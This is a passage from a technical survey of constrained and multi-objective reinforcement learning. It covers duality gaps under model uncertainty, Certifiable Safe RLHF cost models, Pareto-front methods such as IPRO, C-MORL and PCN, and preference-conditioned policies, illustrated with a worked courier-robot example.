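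*Robust* constrained training prepares an agent for the worst environment in a given set. This removes one of the main theoretical supports for Lagrangian methods, the guarantee of a zero duality gap. In a single known environment, the gap is zero under the conditions that Paternain and colleagues gave, so the best multiplier gives the best feasible return. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap can be positive when the environment is uncertain, using a counterexample with only two states, two actions and one uncertain probability.

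The usual proof that the duality gap is zero fails because each policy has its own worst environment, which may also differ between the return and the safety constraint. The achievable results therefore may not form the convex set that the proof relies on. Ma and colleagues note that Lagrangian training may still converge to the best policy despite the counterexample. They also cite a 2024 proof that the gap is zero for a different class of policies.

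Like CRPO, their own algorithm uses no multiplier, but it judges the return and the limits by the worst environment in the set. They prove that it comes close to the best feasible policy under certain conditions, including that the program can calculate the worst-case values. In a grid world, the original CRPO could break the limits in the worst environment, while the new algorithm met them.

### Measured cost and real harm

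All these methods limit a number, which may be a poor measure of harm. Liu and colleagues, who train agents for the worst-case multiplier, give the example of a traffic system trained on average speed when people care about commuting time. With language models, the number usually comes from a cost model trained on human judgements.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* changes both the cost model and the way training uses it. In place of a multiplier that moves up and down, it maximises

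reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

where λ is a fixed penalty. Unlike the Lagrangian, this formula gives no bonus for being safer than necessary. With λ = 2 and a required margin of 4, always taking fast scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 for the courier, always taking careful scores 1, and the (7, 4) mixture scores 7. The mixture is now the only best policy, whereas the best Lagrange multiplier leaves it tied with fast and careful.

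The paper proves that the best policy for this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can score higher only if its extra reward outweighs its penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the extra reward is at most R, so the excess is at most R/λ. But reward models can give negative scores, and if these range from −R to R, the same argument requires λ to be twice as large. In practice, the researchers choose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R.

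The guarantee covers only the average cost, as in Safe RLHF, despite the word "certifiable". The paper says safety holds "in expectation (not per-sample)", because enforcing it for every answer would make training brittle.

The new cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. Safe RLHF's cost model was trained partly on comparisons between answers, and the researchers argue that this can push a safe answer's score into the unsafe range because another answer was even safer. They also found that Safe RLHF's model reacted to keywords, for example by marking as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith.

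Human experts then checked the cost models' verdicts on 1,000 answers from each of two language models:

| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Judged unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | new | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | old | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | new | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | old | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

The new cost model correctly labelled far more of the safe answers as safe, so it is much less likely to make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. But the answers it labelled safe were slightly more likely to be unsafe than with the old one. Even if such a model labelled every answer from a chatbot safe, several in every hundred could still be harmful.

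The language model trained with the new method did improve on Safe RLHF's. People judged its answer more harmless in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and less harmless in 455. The difference was larger on 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. The new model gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF's gave 98. However, the new cost model was used to classify these answers, which probably biases the count in favour of the language model trained against it.

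### Guarantees by method

"Cost" in this table means the cost that the program measures. The conditions are the main ones, not a complete list.

| Method | What it guarantees | During training? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | no safety limit | no | – |
| Preference-conditioned policy | no safety limit by itself | no | – |
| Lagrangian training | average cost over the sequence of policies | no limit on any single policy | best policy for each multiplier; updates never stop |
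| CPO | bounded excess in average cost after each update | yes, but the bound can be too loose to matter | small policy changes |
| Tighter constraint | average cost within the limit | no | finite problem; simulator; averaging over training |
| Fixed penalty | average cost at most ε over the limit | no | large enough penalty; exact optimum |
| CVaR limit | average cost of the worst share of episodes | no | training finds a policy that meets the limit |
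| Sauté RL | total cost of every episode | no | infinite penalty; exact optimum |
| Seldonian test | the user's chosen measure, with error rate δ | no | test data that match real use |
| Shield | no action that the model shows to be unsafe | yes | correct model; a safe action always available |
| Robust constrained training | average cost in the worst environment of a set | no | real environment belongs to the set |

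## Learning a set of policies along the Pareto front

Weighted sums and constraints require the operator to set weights or limits before training starts. An operator who doesn't yet know what to set can train several policies with different trade-offs and choose one after seeing what each achieves. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, call this choosing *a posteriori*. It suits people who can only judge a trade-off from examples, and people whose preferences change. Röpke's traffic signal, for instance, might prioritize reducing long queues at rush hour and reducing emissions at night, and switching between two stored policies takes no new training.

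Deschamps and colleagues point out that learning several policies takes more training than learning one. If the operator knows the weights and doesn't expect them to change, the extra policies are wasted.

### Which policies to keep

An operator who will always choose by a weighted sum needs only the *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. For the courier, this set consists of the fast and careful routes. The middle route is on the Pareto front of single routes, but it is not in the convex coverage set because no choice of weights makes it the best.

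Röpke defines the convex coverage set as the policies that no mixture of the other policies dominates. The middle route is also outside this set, because some mixtures of the fast and careful routes dominate it.

The smaller set is also enough for an operator who allows mixing and cares only about averages. But an operator who wants a margin of at least 4 on every shift, and then as many deliveries as possible, needs the middle route, which the smaller set leaves out. Deschamps and colleagues warn that some papers use the two sets' names interchangeably, although their methods train on weighted sums and can only find the convex coverage set.

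### Measuring a set of policies

Felten and colleagues say that a good approximation of the Pareto front needs policies that are close to the true front and offer a wide range of compromises between the objectives.

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. If that point is (0, 0), the fast route dominates a 10 × 1 rectangle and the careful route a 1 × 10 rectangle. The two overlap in a 1 × 1 square, so together they cover 19. The middle route covers 6 × 4 = 24, but 9 of that was already covered, so adding this route raises the hypervolume by 15, to 34.

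*Expected utility* is the average score of a user who always picks the best policy in the set. Researchers usually assume weighted sums and draw the weights at random:

expected utility = average over **w** of the highest **w**·**v** in the set

With uniformly drawn weights, the courier's two outer routes give 7.75. Adding the middle route changes nothing, because no such user would pick it.

*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower values are better. For each objective, the program sorts the policies' values and sums the squared gaps between neighbours. It then adds these sums across all objectives and divides by the number of policies minus one.

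| Courier's set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and careful | 19 | 7.75 | 162 |
| Fast, middle and careful | 34 | 7.75 | 43 |

Percentage gains in hypervolume can mislead because they depend on the reference point. Moving that point to (−10, −10) raises the hypervolume of the two outer routes to 319. The middle route still adds 15, but the improvement falls from 79% to 5%. Sparsity can also mislead, since two nearly identical policies score very well simply because there is almost no gap between them. All three measures describe the available outcomes and don't show whether an agent follows its setting.

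### Choosing the next weights

Training at a hundred evenly spaced weights would find the courier's two outer routes about fifty times each. *Optimistic linear support*, which Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek introduced in 2014, tries to avoid such wasted runs:

1. Train one policy per objective, with all the weight on that objective.
2. Find the weights at which the best stored policy changes.
3. For each of these weights, calculate the highest score that an undiscovered policy could still have, given the results so far.
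4. Train at the weight where this score exceeds the best stored score by the most.
5. Store any better policy and repeat from step 2, until no possible gain is large enough to matter.

For the courier, the first two runs find the fast and careful policies. The best stored policy changes at a deliveries weight of 0.5, where both score 5.5. The first two runs also show that no route scores above 10 on either objective, so an undiscovered route could score at most 10 at this weight. A third run, trained at this weight, finds nothing better than 5.5. This ends the search and proves that fast and careful are enough for every weight.

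If there were also a route worth (7, 7), the third run would find it, and the best policy would then change at weights of 1/3 and 2/3. At 1/3, careful and the new route would both score 7. The third run would also show that no route's scores add up to more than 14, so the best possible undiscovered route would be (4, 10), which scores 8 at this weight. The largest possible gain would drop from 4.5 to 1.

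The method only needs to check the weights where the best stored policy changes. Between these weights, the best stored score changes linearly, while the best achievable score is either linear or curves upward, so the gap is largest at one of the ends. The proof requires each run to find the best policy for its weights, which cannot be guaranteed with neural networks.

### Storing sets of values

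*Pareto Q-learning*, published by Van Moffaert and Nowé in 2014, uses no weights and can therefore find policies like the middle route. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow. Pareto Q-learning keeps a set of value vectors instead:

1. After an action, the program looks up the value vectors of every action available in the next state and removes the dominated ones.
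2. It multiplies the remaining vectors by the discount factor and adds the average immediate reward to each. The results are the new set for the action just taken.
3. When training is over, the operator picks a vector from the starting state's sets, and the agent takes the action it belongs to.
4. The agent subtracts the reward from the chosen vector, undoes the discount and looks for the remainder in the next state's sets.

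Suppose the courier robot plans several shifts without discounting. The Pareto front has three vectors with one shift left and six with two shifts left: (20, 2), (16, 5), (12, 8), (11, 11), (7, 14) and (2, 20). If the operator picks (11, 11) and the robot takes the fast route first, (1, 10) remains, so it takes the careful route next. The robot balances the two objectives evenly over two shifts without choosing routes at random.

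With three shifts left, the 27 possible plans reduce to nine vectors. Taking the middle route three times gives (18, 12), which is excluded because two fast shifts and one careful shift give (21, 12).

The sets grow much faster when actions have random outcomes. If an action can lead to either of two states with ten vectors each, the agent can combine any plan for one state with any plan for the other, giving up to 100 combinations. The method also needs a table of states and actions, so it does not carry over directly to a robot with continuous joint angles.

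### Predicting which policy to improve

For robots, it is expensive to finish training a policy before deciding what to train next. PGMORL, a 2020 method whose name stands for prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning, makes that decision while its policies are still learning:

1. Train a few policies briefly on evenly spread weights.
2. For each policy, use its training history to predict how further training on various weights would change each objective.
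3. Choose the combinations of policy and weights whose predicted results would most improve the set's hypervolume and sparsity.
4. Train those policies for a fixed number of steps, store the results and repeat.

Suppose two half-trained courier policies achieve (8, 1) and (1, 8), for a hypervolume of 15. The program predicts that more training on deliveries would take the first policy to (9, 1), while training on equal weights would take it to (7, 3). The first result would add 1 to the hypervolume and the second would add 12, so the program trains on equal weights.

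Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the results depend heavily on the accuracy of these predictions. The search for the best combination also becomes much slower with more objectives. Deschamps and colleagues count PGMORL among the methods that can only find a convex coverage set, because it trains on weighted sums.

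### Filling the gaps with constraints

Liu and colleagues' own method, C-MORL, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It starts with weighted sums and then switches to constraints:

1. Train several policies in parallel, usually six, each on its own fixed weights. Keep intermediate versions as well.
2. Remove the dominated policies. From the rest, select the best one on each objective and those with the widest gaps around them.
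3. Starting from each selected policy, raise one objective while keeping every other objective at no less than 90% of its latest value. Do this for each objective in turn.
4. Store the resulting policies, select again and repeat.
5. When a user supplies weights, use the stored policy with the highest weighted sum.

In step 3, C-MORL adds a logarithmic term to the reward for each constrained objective. The term falls towards minus infinity as the objective approaches its minimum, which keeps the policy away from that minimum. Each minimum depends on the latest value, so it can fall at every step and may be as low as 35% of the original value after ten steps. These minimums are therefore not safety thresholds. The rule for setting them also assumes positive returns. If energy use appears as a return of −10, the minimum is 90% of that, or −9, and the starting policy already violates it. An engineer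 would first have to add a constant to make such returns positive.

Training with constraints can produce policies that no choice of weights would produce. For example, maximizing deliveries while keeping safety at least 4 leads to the middle route if the courier cannot mix routes. But step 5 would never select that route for a user, because it uses a weighted sum again. The operator would have to pick the route directly from the stored set.

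Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks with two to nine objectives. The table compares its average results with the best competing method on each measure:

| Task | Objectives | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cart | 3 | +12% | −7% |
| Lunar lander | 4 | +6% | +30% |
| Fruit tree (six nutrients) | 6 | +0.3% | +6% |
| Hopping robot | 2 | +10% | +9% |
| Hopping robot | 3 | +18% | +7% |
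| Four-legged robot | 2 | +1% | +0.2% |
| Four-legged robot | 3 | +7% | +7% |
| Humanoid robot | 2 | +4% | +1% |
| Building heating | 3 | +15% | +6% |
| Building heating | 9 | +9% | +1% |

C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks and the highest expected utility on nine, but several of these leads are smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's introduction mentions up to 35% more hypervolume, yet the largest lead over the best competitor is 18%. C-MORL had the best sparsity on only four tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that some competitors scored well on sparsity because they covered only a small part of the front.

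The nine objectives in the heating task are comfort, energy cost and steady power use on each of three floors. A 9% lead in nine-dimensional volume corresponds to only about 1% per objective, which is in line with the gain in expected utility.

The choice of starting policies also affects the result. With a fixed training budget on the two-objective hopping robot, six starting policies gave slightly more hypervolume than eleven, which each received less training. On the three-objective four-legged robot, selecting policies by the gaps around them gave 5% more hypervolume than random selection, but that comparison used only three runs per method, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

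### Ruling out regions of the front

None of these robot methods can tell the operator whether an important policy is still missing. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Conquer*, address this with IPRO (iterated Pareto referent optimisation), which keeps track of where undiscovered policies could still be:

1. Train for the highest and lowest value of each objective. These values form a box that contains the whole front.
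2. Pick a corner of the unexplored region and search for a policy that beats it on every objective.
3. If the search finds one, store it. Ignore everything it dominates, and rule out everything better than it on all objectives as impossible.
4. If the search finds nothing, rule out everything that beats the corner on all objectives.
5. Repeat until every point that remains possible is within a chosen tolerance of a stored policy.

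For the courier, step 1 finds fast and careful. Any other useful route must beat (1, 1) on both objectives, and a search for such a route finds middle. The program then searches the two remaining regions, one for routes with more than 1 delivery and a margin above 4, and the other for routes with more than 6 deliveries and a margin above 1. It finds nothing in either, which proves that fast, careful and middle are the complete front of single routes.

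IPRO also gives an upper limit on the *approximation error* at every stage. This error is the distance from the most poorly covered policy on the front to the nearest stored one, where distance is the largest difference on any objective. With only fast and careful stored, the true error is 4, because middle makes 4 fewer deliveries than fast. Before IPRO finds middle, it can calculate that the error is at most 9. After it finds middle, the limit drops to 5, then to 3 and 0 as the last two searches fail.

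Each search is an ordinary constrained problem of maximising the sum of the objectives while keeping each one above the corner by at least the tolerance. Röpke and colleagues instead used a Chebyshev rule in their experiments, which rewards the policy for its smallest margin over the corner in any objective, plus a small share of the total margin.

IPRO provably reaches any positive tolerance after a finite number of searches, provided that each search finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. If every objective's range is ten times the tolerance, the worst case is 19 searches with two objectives, 3,439 with four and about 613 million with nine.

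Neural networks do not meet the condition in the proof. If a later search finds a policy in a region that IPRO had ruled out, the program corrects its records. But if training fails to find the courier's middle route in the first search, the program rules out the whole remaining region and stops. No later search can then expose the mistake, and the reported error is 0 when the true error is 4.

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three standard learning algorithms. On Deep Sea Treasure, whose front has dents, two of the three versions of IPRO found the whole front in every run, as did a competing method designed for environments without randomness. GPI-LS, a descendant of optimistic linear support, had an average error of 5.2. On the mining cart, whose front has no dents, GPI-LS had an error of 0.42 and the best version of IPRO 0.54. On a robot arm with four objectives, errors ranged from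 2.8 to 15.0 for IPRO and from 8.5 to 19.0 for its competitors. They estimated the true fronts by pooling the policies that all the methods found, so a policy that every method missed would not count as an error. IPRO usually needed more training data because it learned one policy at a time.

### What the 2026 dissertation adds

Röpke's dissertation gives the conditions under which IPRO converges to the exact Pareto front, with a tolerance of zero. The algorithm must eventually return to every region that may still contain undiscovered parts of the front, and each search there must have some minimum chance of real progress. Otherwise, it could keep making ever smaller improvements in one region forever.

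The dissertation also shows that the error limit can remain too high. Suppose the program has found (10, 0) and (0, 10), is missing only (5, 5) from the front, and every other policy is worth (5, y) with y below 5. The searches may find (5, 4), then (5, 4.5), and so on. The true error shrinks towards zero, but the limit stays at 5. An operator who waits for the limit to fall would train indefinitely for almost no benefit. This can happen when the search accepts a policy even though another one matches it on one objective and beats it on the rest.

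Another part of the dissertation, based on a 2023 paper, raises doubts about learning a front built from averages. Suppose the operator scores each shift by √d + √s and then averages the scores, which is the ESR criterion. Middle scores 4.45, while fast, careful and every mixture of the two score 4.16. But if mixing is allowed, middle is no longer on the Pareto front, so the front lacks the policy this operator wants.

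Röpke therefore defines a larger set, the *distributional undominated set*, which compares the probabilities of all possible returns rather than just the averages. It contains the whole Pareto front. Another subset contains the best policies for everyone who maximises expected utility and is risk-averse in a specific technical sense. Röpke extended Pareto Q-learning to learn the larger set, and recommends learning it first and removing policies as the operator's preferences become clearer. The method needs a lot of memory and computation.

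### What a large set costs

The number of trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights are set in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide them between two objectives, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine. On the nine-objective heating task, PGMORL, GPI-LS and a third method had not finished after 100 hours. C-MORL finished because the number of training problems it solves grows only linearly with the number of objectives, but its stored policies are spread more thinly over a much larger space.

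Measuring the result also becomes harder. For nine objectives, Liu and colleagues calculated expected utility with weights in steps of 0.5, which gives only 45 settings, each with all the weight on one or two objectives. Their calculation therefore gives no direct evidence about a user who cares about comfort, cost and steady power use at the same time.

Methods can save training time by sharing what they learn between policies. Felten and colleagues note that policies for similar weights often have parts in common, so training them together usually helps. IPRO's networks take the corner as an input and reuse what they learned in earlier searches, which is a step towards using a single network for all trade-offs.

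Someone still has to choose a policy from the set. A person can compare three courier routes at a glance, but not hundreds of policies on nine objectives, so a large set usually needs software that asks the user questions. The operator can first remove every policy that breaks a safety threshold. None of the methods does this automatically, so the courier's set still includes the fast route, which has a margin of 1.

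A stored set helps with safety because it is finite, so engineers can test and approve each policy before anyone uses it. They should test on new runs, because a program that measures hundreds of policies and keeps those that appear undominated will tend to keep some that scored well by luck. The real safety margins of those policies will be lower than the measured ones.

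## Training one policy that takes the trade-off as an input

A stored set of policies offers only the trade-offs that training produced. A preference-conditioned policy lets the operator choose any trade-off in a continuous range, but engineers can no longer approve each behaviour individually.

### The basic algorithm

Recent work on robots mostly uses multi-objective PPO, or MOPPO, which repeats these steps:

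1. Draw a set of weights at random at the start of each episode.
2. Give the weights to two networks. The policy network picks actions, and the value network predicts the return on each objective separately.
3. Let the agent act, and record its rewards as a list.
4. For each action, subtract the predicted returns from the returns that followed. This gives one advantage per objective.
5. Multiply the advantages by the weights and add them up. PPO then makes actions with a positive total more likely under those weights.

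Suppose the program draws a deliveries weight of 0.7 and the value network predicts (6, 5) for the courier robot. The robot takes the careful route and gets (1, 10), so its advantages are −5 and 5. The weighted total is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2, so the careful route becomes less likely at that weight. With a weight of 0.2 and the same prediction, the total would be 3, and the careful route would become more likely.

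After enough episodes, the robot should take the careful route at weights below 0.5 and the fast route at weights above it. As with any weighted sum, changing the weight therefore still switches the robot abruptly from one route to the other.

As a baseline, de las Heras Molins and colleagues ran the same algorithm without giving the networks the weights as input. Such an agent can only learn what works best on average over all the weights. For the courier, the average weight is 0.5, where fast and careful tie.

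The weights can be chosen in ways other than a uniform draw. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) starts each round of training with a selected weight and draws the weights for later episodes from a stored set.

### From Q-learning to PPO

Abels, Roijers and colleagues made the approach practical for neural networks in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wanted an agent that adapts when the weights change during use, for example because fuel gets more expensive. Their network takes the weights as an input and outputs one value per objective for every action.

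A network that trains only on the current weights forgets how to act under earlier ones, so they trained on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn from earlier ones. The network's *replay buffer*, the store of past experience it learns from, also fills up with experience from the latest weights. To keep the stored experience varied, they added a second store for whole episodes with widely differing returns.

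Their test was Minecart, a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The weights changed abruptly every 50,000 steps. The table shows how far the agents fell short of the best possible score per episode, late in training:

| Weights used in training | Ordinary store | With the varied store |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights, not shown to the network | 0.275 | 0.207 |
| Current weights | 0.316 | 0.088 |
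| Random earlier weights | 0.218 | 0.102 |
| Both current and earlier weights | 0.184 | 0.068 |

Separate networks for different weights eventually did about as well as the single network, with a shortfall of 0.063. But when the weights kept drifting, no separate network had time to learn, and their shortfall was 0.67, compared with 0.069 for the single network. Predicting each objective separately also helped. In the first test, a network that did so had a shortfall of 0.218, compared with 0.302 for one that chose its training weights in the same way but predicted only the weighted total.

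Envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) introduced in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, addresses a different inefficiency. A network may already have found a good solution under one setting without using it for another. Suppose the courier is at a junction, and its later turns decide the route. At a deliveries weight of 0.8, the network still expects to end up with (1, 10), while at 0.3 it expects (10, 1). Both are the wrong way round. An ordinary update at 0.8 looks only at the network's predictions for 0.8. The envelope update also looks at its predictions for other weights and picks whichever scores highest at 0.8:

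target = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**\*), where a\* and **w**\* maximise **w**·**Q**(s′, a, **w**′) over all actions a and weights **w**′

At a weight of 0.8, (10, 1) scores 8.2 and (1, 10) scores 2.8, so the update immediately adopts (10, 1). The program cannot check every possible **w**′, so it checks a sample.

Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges. Each round multiplies the largest error in the weighted values by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error halves in about seven rounds. The proof does not cover errors made by a neural network, and in practice the method can be unstable. When Terekhov and Gulcehre tested it for *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some runs did well early and collapsed later, so they reported the best hypervolume it reached during training instead of the final one.

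Their own method, MOPPO, did not collapse in this way, but its agents stopped exploring if the bonus for random behaviour was too small. With a bonus of 0.001, all 12 configurations they tried failed. They replaced the fixed bonus with a multiplier that keeps randomness near a planned level, which starts high and later falls.

| Method | Minecart: hypervolume | Minecart: expected utility | Robot arm: hypervolume (millions) | Robot arm: expected utility |
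|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPPO, separate input layer per objective | 132.7 | 0.27 | 26.4 | 19.1 |
| MOPPO, state and weights multiplied together | 84.2 | 0.03 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 104.7 | 0.34 | 27.3 | 19.8 |

The best way to feed in the weights depends on the task, since the design that did better on Minecart did worse on the robot arm. On Minecart, Envelope Q-learning had lower hypervolume than the better MOPPO network but higher expected utility, so a user with randomly drawn weights would have done better on average with Envelope Q-learning. Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute part of MOPPO's lead in hypervolume to its random action choices, which fill in the front between fixed policies.

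MOPPO also divides each objective's advantage by a running standard deviation before applying the weights, so that the objective with the largest scale doesn't dominate. As with GDPO, the operator's weights are then no longer exchange rates between the objectives' original units.

### Asking for a result

An operator may find it easier to ask for "6 deliveries and a margin of 4" than to choose weights. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, built a policy that takes such a target return as its input, together with the number of steps it has left. The method, PCN for short, turns reinforcement learning into a classification problem:

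1. Run some random episodes.
2. For every step of every episode, store the state, the return that followed, the number of steps that remained and the action taken.
3. Train the network to predict the action from the other three.
4. Pick a non-dominated return from the store and raise one objective slightly. Ask the network for this new target, and add the resulting episodes to the store.
5. Discard episodes that are far from the best results or too similar to others, and repeat from step 3.

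During an episode, the program subtracts each reward from the target, much as Pareto Q-learning does.

PCN does not use a weighted sum, so the courier can learn the middle route by storing it as the action that led to (6, 4). On the dented version of Deep Sea Treasure, PCN was the only one of three methods to find all ten policies. It also worked on a test problem with up to nine objectives.

PCN has trouble when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a shortcut gives the courier (10, 10) when a gate is open and (0, 0) when it is closed, each half the time. Every stored episode with a return of (10, 10) used the shortcut, so the network learns to take it whenever someone asks for (10, 10). The average return is then (5, 5), which is worse than choosing between fast and careful by coin toss. Terekhov and Gulcehre left PCN out of their tests on a random version of Minecart for a similar reason.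 On the version without randomness, PCN's hypervolume was 106.7, compared with 136.2 for their best MOPPO network.

The policy can also take a threshold as an input. The designer samples one for each episode, gives it to the policy and penalises the agent for missing it. Sauté RL similarly gives the policy its remaining safety budget, and policies that take Lagrange multipliers as inputs can adapt to a new threshold without retraining.

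### Requests that no policy can meet

Target returns and thresholds can be impossible to meet, but every set of weights has at least one best policy, or policies that come arbitrarily close to the best score.

If the operator asks a PCN courier for (8, 8), the network still picks a route, because it scores every action and has no option for rejecting a request. No stored episode ever returned (8, 8), so the training data doesn't determine which route it picks, and it could pick the fast one, with a margin of 1. Reymond and colleagues expect reliable behaviour only for targets within the range of past results or slightly beyond it, which is why step 4 raises the target by at most one standard deviation. A simple safeguard is to compare each request with the stored results before the robot starts. For (8, 8), the nearest single route is the middle one, so the program could offer the operator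 (6, 4) instead.

With thresholds, the robot's choice depends on the penalty for missing them. Suppose the operator demands a safety margin of 11, which no route has. If the penalty is a fixed 20 points, every route loses the same amount, so the robot takes the fast route, which delivers the most but is the least safe. If the penalty is 2 points for each point of shortfall, fast scores 10 − 20 = −10, middle 6 − 14 = −8 and careful 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot takes the careful route. A designer who lets users type in thresholds should therefore make the penalty grow with the shortfall and warn users when a threshold cannot be met.

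### Relabelling old experience

The results of a past shift do not depend on the weights the robot had at the time. A careful shift gave (1, 10) whatever the operator had asked for, so a program can store that shift with one set of weights and learn from it using another.

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) apply this in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They start from CAPQL, the algorithm that Lu, Herman and Yu built around their bonus for randomness. CAPQL trains on each experience only with the weights used to collect it. Hindsight preference replay stores extra copies with other weights, which it chooses in two ways:

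- It draws some weights at random from the neighbourhood of the original ones.
- At the end of an episode, it makes the weights roughly proportional to the returns. It first applies the function log(1 + eˣ) to each return, which turns negative numbers into small positive ones.

The second rule labels the careful shift with a deliveries weight of about 0.12, which suits that route, but it labels a middle shift with about 0.6, a weight at which the fast route would score higher. This mismatch is harmless by itself, because the value network can learn from poor choices as well as good ones. However, the rule depends on units, and it gives a weight near zero to an objective with a large negative return, such as an energy penalty. Shianifar and colleagues also describe filters that reject new weights that fit the episode's returns badly.

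They tested the method on six simulated locomotion tasks with two objectives each, using 300,000 steps and five runs per task. Hypervolume rose on five tasks and expected utility on four. The largest gain was on the humanoid, where expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613 and hypervolume from 0.5 to 9.6 million. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, hypervolume fell from 8.7 to 6.0 million, and expected utility was about the same. The gaps between solutions also widened on four tasks. Shianifar and colleagues suggest relabelling less near the end of training to fill them in.

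The basic idea was in use before it had this name. Felten and colleagues had compared the double training of Abels and colleagues to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that relabels failed attempts with the goals they happened to reach. Yang and colleagues also reused experience under newly drawn weights. The 2025 paper adds new rules for choosing the weights and evidence that they help a newer algorithm. MOPPO benefits less from this idea because PPO learns from fresh experience and discards it after a few updates.

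### A dial without jumps

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that smooth Chebyshev scalarization avoids the jumps that weighted sums produce. Their result has three parts:

- Each setting has exactly one best value vector, and it lies on the Pareto front.
- Every point on the front is the best one for some setting.
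- The best value vector moves continuously with the setting. A change of x in the setting moves it by at most a constant times x.

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and some chance of starting in each state. The policy may randomise, and the operator must judge it by its average results. The ideal point must be at least as good as the best achievable value on each objective. Every weight must be positive and, for the third part, above some fixed minimum.

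The courier meets these conditions if the operator allows mixing. With the ideal point at (10, 10), a deliveries weight of w and a smoothing parameter of μ, the best share of fast shifts is

p = w + (μ/9) × log(w / (1 − w))

with p cut off at 0 and 1. At μ = 1 this gives:

| Weight on deliveries | Weighted sum | Smooth Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1, 10) | (2.9, 8.1) |
| 0.4 | (1, 10) | (4.2, 6.8) |
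| 0.5 | any mixture | (5.5, 5.5) |
| 0.6 | (10, 1) | (6.8, 4.2) |
| 0.7 | (10, 1) | (8.1, 2.9) |

Most operators probably imagine this kind of dial when they hear of an adjustable agent. However, a continuous change can still be steep. At μ = 20, the courier goes from almost always careful to almost always fast between weights of 0.45 and 0.55. If the operator forbids mixing, the result no longer applies and the jumps return.

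Kubo and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding these policies, called concave mirror descent policy iteration (CMDPI). For a given setting, each round does the following:

1. Measure the current policy's average return on every objective.
2. Work out how much a small gain on each objective would improve the smooth Chebyshev score, and use these numbers as temporary weights.
3. Combine the rewards with the temporary weights, and improve the policy on the result. Charge it a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

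Suppose the setting is 0.5 with μ = 1, and the courier currently takes the fast route on 80% of shifts, averaging 8.2 deliveries and 2.8 points of safety. This is 1.8 deliveries and 7.2 points of safety short of the ideal point. Safety therefore gets about 15 times the weight of deliveries in the next round, which pushes the courier back towards careful shifts. The penalty keeps it from switching to them entirely. After k rounds, the gap to the best score is at most a constant divided by k.

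The proofs cover tables of states and actions, and Kubo and colleagues offer none for neural networks. They tested a network version on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, using eight runs of 2 million steps per task. The table gives each method's average rank among six, where 1 is best:

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
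| PCSAC (simpler version of CMDPI) | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |

CMDPI clearly leads on hypervolume, but its lead on expected utility is well within the margin of error. None of these metrics measures whether the trained networks respond to the setting as smoothly as the exact solutions do according to the theorem.

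The full update was hard to run stably on simulated robots with continuous actions, so Kubo and colleagues tested only the simpler version there. It tied for the best hypervolume rank among four methods that learn without a model of the environment. Among three methods that learn such a model, it ranked first on hypervolume and expected utility.

### Two objectives on a humanoid, seven on a biped

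Li and colleagues, whose humanoid trades energy against robustness, trained it with a form of MOPPO. Only the two rewards in conflict get adjustable weights. The rewards for the task itself always count in full, so no setting can tell the robot to stop trying to stand up:

advantage = w₁ × (advantage on objective 1) + w₂ × (advantage on objective 2) + (advantage on the task)

They found that adding the weights to the robot's other inputs was often not enough to control its movements. Their policy therefore contains five smaller networks, called experts, spaced evenly along the line from one objective to the other. A fixed formula based on the weights sets how much each expert contributes. Using this formula instead of letting the network learn how to combine the experts raised hypervolume from 306 to 314 for getting up and from 0.14 to 0.20 for walking. The formula works only with two objectives.

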